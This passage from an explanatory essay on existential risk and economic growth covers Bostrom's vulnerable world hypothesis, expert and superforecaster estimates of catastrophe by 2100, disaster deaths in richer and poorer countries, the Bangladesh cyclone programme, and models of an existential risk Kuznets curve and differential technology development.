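Ord's estimate of the natural risk is based on a very long record, but his much larger estimate of the human-made risk is his own judgement, and he warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. His estimate for nuclear war is only ten times the natural risk, so the claim that the total has grown more than a thousandfold depends mainly on his estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and unforeseen dangers. Technology has also reduced some natural risks. Astronomers have found nearly all the asteroids large enough to cause a global catastrophe, and in 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small one by crashing a spacecraft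 into it.

Bostrom made a more general argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large factories, but physicists did not know this until they studied the problem. Bostrom asked how civilisation would have survived if people could have made nuclear bombs at home from common materials.

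Suppose a million people could each build such a weapon, and each had a one in a million chance per year of using it. The chance of at least one attack in any given year would be 63%. Improving ordinary safety would not help much, because one determined person would be enough to carry out an attack.

The hypothesis is that if invention continues, it will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world greatly strengthens its ability to prevent it. Bostrom defined devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population. He did not claim to have proved the hypothesis, but thought it unreasonable to be confident that it was false. He considered two remedies, effective global governance and policing strict enough to stop almost anyone from causing devastation. Such policing might require constant surveillance of everybody.

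One objection is that inventions can also make earlier ones less dangerous. Cheap vaccines and better protective equipment would reduce the danger from an engineered virus without anyone watching every laboratory. Slowing all research could delay these protections and leave people exposed for longer. But the protections would have to arrive in time, and some dangerous technologies may have no defense. Another objection, which Bostrom acknowledged, is that a world government with total surveillance could become a permanent tyranny, which he would also count as an existential catastrophe.

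The history of invention is weak evidence about whether a future technology could destroy civilisation. No invention has done so yet, but future technologies, such as engineered pathogens, may differ from past ones in ways that make such a catastrophe more likely.

### What forecasters expect

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to estimate the chance of various disasters by 2100. Eighty were specialists in AI, biological risks, nuclear war, climate change or existential risk in general. The other 89 were superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting political and economic events. Participants first made their own forecasts, then discussed them in teams and tried to persuade each other.

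The institute could reward accuracy on questions that would have answers within a few years. Since it could not wait until 2100, it also asked participants to predict what other forecasters would say, and rewarded them for getting that right. These were the median estimates:

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A catastrophe kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 9% | 20% |
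| Human extinction | 1% | 6% |
| AI causes such a catastrophe | 2% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.4% | 3% |

For the two AI questions, the specialists are people who work on AI. Even the more optimistic group gave a 9% chance of a catastrophe by 2100. That is about 0.12% a year, close to the example of a catastrophe that causes 800,000 expected deaths a year, so this group expected rare catastrophes to kill, on average, almost as many people as road crashes do.

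Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap between the specialists and the superforecasters. Each group had a reason to distrust the other. Many specialists had chosen their field because they already thought the danger was serious, and superforecasters had earned their reputations on questions about the next year or two.

People's estimates of small probabilities also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a related survey of the public, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 5%. When the researchers gave examples of unlikely events, such as dying from a lightning strike, and asked for an answer in the form "one in X", the median fell to one in 15 million. Surveys that ask for a percentage may therefore greatly overstate how much risk people believe there is.

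By 2025 the institute could check some of the shorter-term forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and the specialists 8.6%. On three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, the superforecasters had given AI a 7–20% chance of doing as well as it did, and the specialists 21–44%.

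This is a reason to doubt the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk where they were based on an expectation of slow progress. It does not show that the specialists were right about extinction, since a system can win medals in mathematics without endangering anyone. Across all subjects in the tournament, the two groups were about equally accurate in the short run. The institute found no clear relationship between forecasters' accuracy so far and how likely they thought extinction was.

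## Whether richer societies buy more safety

Some economists argue that growth makes people safer because a richer society can pay to prevent disasters it has not yet suffered. For example, a town with enough money can build a sea wall before its first flood.

### Storms and floods

In *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (2005), the economist Matthew Kahn compared 73 countries from 1980 to 2002. Richer countries had about as many natural disasters as poorer ones but fewer deaths. Democracies and countries with better institutions also had fewer deaths.

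Formetta and Feyen (2019), in *Empirical evidence of declining global vulnerability to climate-related hazards*, studied 16,412 floods, storms, heatwaves and other weather disasters from 1980 to 2016. They drew a circle around each one and used population maps to estimate how many people were exposed. Deaths per person exposed fell about 6.5-fold between the 1980s and 2007–2016. The rate was still 4.4 times as high in poorer countries as in richer ones, though that gap had more than halved. Extra income made the most difference where people were poorest.

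The 6.5-fold fall applies to typical disasters, because the calculation uses each year's median death rate. If insurers and journalists now record more of the minor storms that kill few people, the median drops without anyone becoming safer. Total deaths showed no significant trend, while the world's population grew by about two-thirds. Two heatwaves, in Europe in 2003 and Russia in 2010, caused 15% of all the deaths in the data, and neither struck a poor region.

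Our World in Data's *The world has become more resilient to disasters* cites another estimate, from the World Meteorological Organization, that deaths from weather disasters fell almost threefold between 1970 and 2019. It points out that poor people often lack solid homes and the savings to recover. Many people still lack these, and a World Bank paper by Hill, Gorgulu and colleagues (2025) estimates that one-fifth of the world's population is at high risk from climate-related hazards.

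### Cyclones in Bangladesh

In November 1970 a cyclone pushed the sea over the low coast of what is now Bangladesh and killed at least 300,000 people. That was roughly half the deaths in the World Meteorological Organization's figures for the 1970s, so the threefold decline in deaths depends heavily on this one storm.

In 1972 Bangladesh's government and the Red Cross set up the Cyclone Preparedness Programme. Its volunteers carry warnings from village to village and help people reach shelters, which are raised concrete buildings that often double as schools. Shelters were still scarce in April 1991, when a cyclone killed about 139,000 people. Caryn Bern and colleagues (1993) surveyed households afterwards and found that nearly 22% of the people who had not reached a concrete or brick building died, while everyone who had reached one survived.

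Bangladesh and foreign donors then built many more shelters. Cyclone Sidr, another very powerful storm, killed about 3,400 people in 2007, when the average income in Bangladesh was only about $550 a year. Six months later Cyclone Nargis killed about 138,000 people in Myanmar, which was similarly poor but gave its people little effective warning. The comparison is imperfect, since a mangrove forest absorbed part of Sidr's force. In 2020 Cyclone Amphan killed fewer than 50 people in Bangladesh, after the authorities moved more than 2 million to shelters.

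Most of the improvement therefore came before Bangladesh was rich, though it relied on donors' money and on weather satellites built by richer countries. It also followed two disasters, so it is better evidence for the learning cycle than for the effect of economic growth.

### "Richer is safer"

Aaron Wildavsky published an article called "Richer Is Safer" in 1980. *Risks in the Modern World*, a summary of his ideas by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation, explains that wealthier people can buy better food, live in safer neighbourhoods and see doctors more often. Wildavsky concluded that an expensive safety rule can kill people by making them poorer, so it should have to save more lives than it takes. Randall Lutter, John Morrall and Kip Viscusi (1999) estimated that every $15 million of regulatory costs leads to one death. By that estimate, a rule that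 costs $150 million a year has to save more than ten lives a year to reduce deaths overall.

This reasoning works only if wealth causes health. Rich people live longer, but illness also makes people poor, and education may make them both richer and healthier. Lotteries offer a cleaner test because winners are no healthier than losers beforehand. David Cesarini and colleagues (2016) followed Swedish lottery players and found no evidence that winning reduced adults' risk of death. They ruled out an effect even a sixth as large as the difference in death rates between richer and poorer Swedes.

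Sweden gives everyone health care, so money may matter more elsewhere. A richer country can also buy things that an individual lottery winner can't, such as sewers and storm warnings. Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers (1996) studied developing countries and tried to isolate changes in income unrelated to health. They estimated that a 10% rise in national income reduces infant and child mortality by 2–4%. But Preston attributed most of the gain in life expectancy between the 1930s and 1960s to causes other than income. Wildavsky's slogan is well supported for poor countries, but the evidence that costly rules kill people in rich ones is much weaker.

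### Why a richer society would pay more for safety

In *Life and Growth*, Jones (2016) explains why people might spend a growing share of their income on staying alive as they get richer. Each additional car adds less to someone's life than the one before. But an extra year of life becomes more enjoyable as income rises, so at some point people would rather live longer than own more things.

Suppose the benefit of a year of life is 5 − 1/*c*, where *c* is a person's consumption in units of $40,000. The marginal benefit of consumption is then 1/*c*², which falls by three-quarters each time consumption doubles. Dividing the benefit of a year of life by the marginal benefit of consumption gives the value of that year in units of consumption, 5*c*² − *c*. One extra day is worth 1/365 of that.

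| Yearly consumption | Value of a year of life | Worth paying for one extra day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $40,000 | $160,000 | about $440 |
| $80,000 | $720,000 | about $1,970 |
| $160,000 | $3,040,000 | about $8,330 |

Suppose one society consumes twice as much as another and values a year of life 4.5 times as much. If a safety measure costs $1,000 per person and adds a day to the average life, the richer society should buy it and the poorer one should reject it.

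The result depends on how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable as people consume more, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma), set to 2 in this example. If γ is above 1, the value of life keeps growing faster than consumption, and Jones finds that the best rate of consumption growth may be far below the highest possible rate. If γ is below 1, the value of life eventually grows only as fast as consumption.

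Health spending fits the theory. It rose from about 5% of the American economy in 1960 to about 18% in 2024. Hall and Jones fitted a similar model to American data and projected a share of 33% by the middle of the century. But an ageing population, generous insurance and high prices also raise spending, so not all of the increase reflects a choice to buy longer lives.

### Danger that rises and then falls

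Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, apply the same reasoning to disasters that could end civilisation. Philip Trammell is an economist, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote an earlier version alone, now runs an investment firm. They assume that the yearly risk of catastrophe is

δ = *k* × *A*^α × *x*^β

Here *k* is a constant and *A* is the level of technology, which also sets the most that society could consume. Society consumes a share *x* of that maximum and gives up the rest for safety, for example by banning a dangerous process or paying for early detection of pandemics.

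In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main example, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people consume everything they can, the risk doubles. If they instead keep consumption at its old level, *x* drops to a half and the risk becomes 2 × (½)², or half of what it was. A poor society prefers the extra consumption, so the risk rises at first. Once people are rich enough, they start to give up some consumption for safety, and the risk falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets, who thought inequality rises and then falls as countries develop.

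Three assumptions do most of the work:

- γ must be above 1. Otherwise the risk never falls fast enough, and a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually.
- β must be greater than α, so that a society can reduce the danger by spending all its gains on safety. If even that is not enough, people can avoid catastrophe only by letting consumption fall towards zero.
- A government must choose the best policy for society as a whole.

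Although risk eventually falls in the model, survival is not assured, even under an ideal government. Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate a world that faces a 0.1% yearly risk today, with the danger peaking in about 25 years, and find that it has about a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. Their formulas imply that in the long run the risk falls by only 0.4% a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve. A century after the peak, people would be giving up at least 70% of their potential consumption. Some of these numbers were chosen to make the graph clear, so the 65% is not a forecast.

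Faster growth helps in this model because it shortens the dangerous period. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises the chance of survival by 0.7 percentage points. But this benefit depends on the danger coming from technologies that already exist. Jones also considered a version in which developing each new technology carries its own chance of catastrophe, much like drawing a ball from Bostrom's urn. Developing the same technologies faster does not reduce that risk, and running many risky experiments at once could increase it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a newer version, still conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero.

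### Who pays for safety that everyone shares

Pollution offers a partial test of the theory. American emissions of sulphur dioxide, which damages the lungs of people nearby, have fallen by more than 90% since 1970, mostly because of clean air laws. But world emissions of carbon dioxide, whose harm spreads across the whole planet, have kept rising. Rich countries have been much quicker to buy safety for their own citizens than for people elsewhere.

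A country may not fund a safety programme that is worthwhile for the world if most of the benefit goes to other countries. Suppose a programme costs one country $10 billion and prevents $100 billion of expected harm worldwide, 5% of which would have fallen on that country. The country would pay $10 billion to save itself $5 billion, so it waits for someone else to act. Countries did overcome this problem to save the ozone layer, but few companies made the gases that damaged it, and the substitutes were cheap.

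Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, or roughly one dollar in every 850,000 of its income. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this figure leaves out most of what matters, such as the cost of regulation and of efforts against smaller disasters. But they also cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley (2024), who argue that governments spend far too little even by ordinary cost-benefit standards. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) call current AI safety efforts "vastly insufficient".

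Rivalry is a harder problem, because it gives rich countries a reason to spend money on things that increase risk. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of Aschenbrenner's early draft, Shulman objected that a country afraid of being conquered will build dangerous weapons however much its people consume. The Cold War supports his objection. Americans and Soviets both grew much richer between 1950 and the mid-1980s, while the world's nuclear arsenals grew to their largest size. Wealth paid for safer bombs as well as more of them. The steepest cuts to the arsenals came when the rivalry eased.

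Societies may also become rich enough to buy safety only after the danger has arrived. In the model, technology makes people richer at the same rate as it makes the world more dangerous, but a real technology can threaten everyone while adding almost nothing to incomes, as mirror bacteria would. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give their own example, in which protective policies improve at a fixed pace. If dangerous technology speeds up and outpaces those policies, the chance of long-term survival drops to zero.

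Societies also get rich at different times. Suppose the two societies in the first rows of the table both have laboratories that could start a pandemic, and safe equipment is worth buying only at the higher income. Only the richer society buys it, so a virus from the poorer one's laboratory can still infect both.

### Protective technologies first

Growth brings dangerous and protective technologies in whatever order people invent them. Differential technology development, which Bostrom proposed in 2002 and Crawford also favours, means trying to change that order. Suppose a tool for making viruses will arrive in ten years and a reliable defence in twenty. If the risk of disaster is 1% a year in between, the total risk over those ten years is about 10%. If governments could delay the tool by five years and speed up the defence by five, both would arrive at the same time.

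Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues (2022) describe three kinds of technology worth speeding up. Some make a dangerous technology safer, as strong links did for nuclear bombs. Others protect people without changing that technology, as vaccines do. The third kind are substitutes that provide the same benefit with less risk, like the gases and designs that replaced CFCs. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may work better than speeding or slowing all research. They also note that some protections cover many dangers. Monitoring sewage for new viruses costs the same however many laboratories are running experiments, whereas each laboratory needs its own safety cabinets.

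*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that even a few years of this approach could be quite valuable if AI is about to transform the world. But it is hard to decide which technologies count as protective. Biologists who make bird flu more contagious say they are helping to prepare vaccines. The astronomer Carl Sagan and his colleague Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that a system for pushing asteroids away from Earth could also push one towards it. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences, partly because a country that felt safe behind a shield might be more willing to attack.

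Sometimes nobody can tell in advance whether a technology will make people safer overall. In 1930, CFCs were a protective technology because the known danger was poisonous refrigerants, but they were later found to damage the ozone layer. AI researchers concerned about safety helped develop a method of training models on human judgements of their answers. It made chatbots more obedient and less offensive, but also far more useful, which helped start the commercial race to build more powerful ones.

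Governments can reduce the danger of a wrong guess by favouring protections that are hard to turn into weapons. Better ventilation removes viruses from the air whether they came from an animal, an accident or an attack, and it would be little help to anyone trying to start a pandemic. A country can also install it without its rivals' agreement, whereas delaying a dangerous technology usually requires every country able to build it to cooperate.
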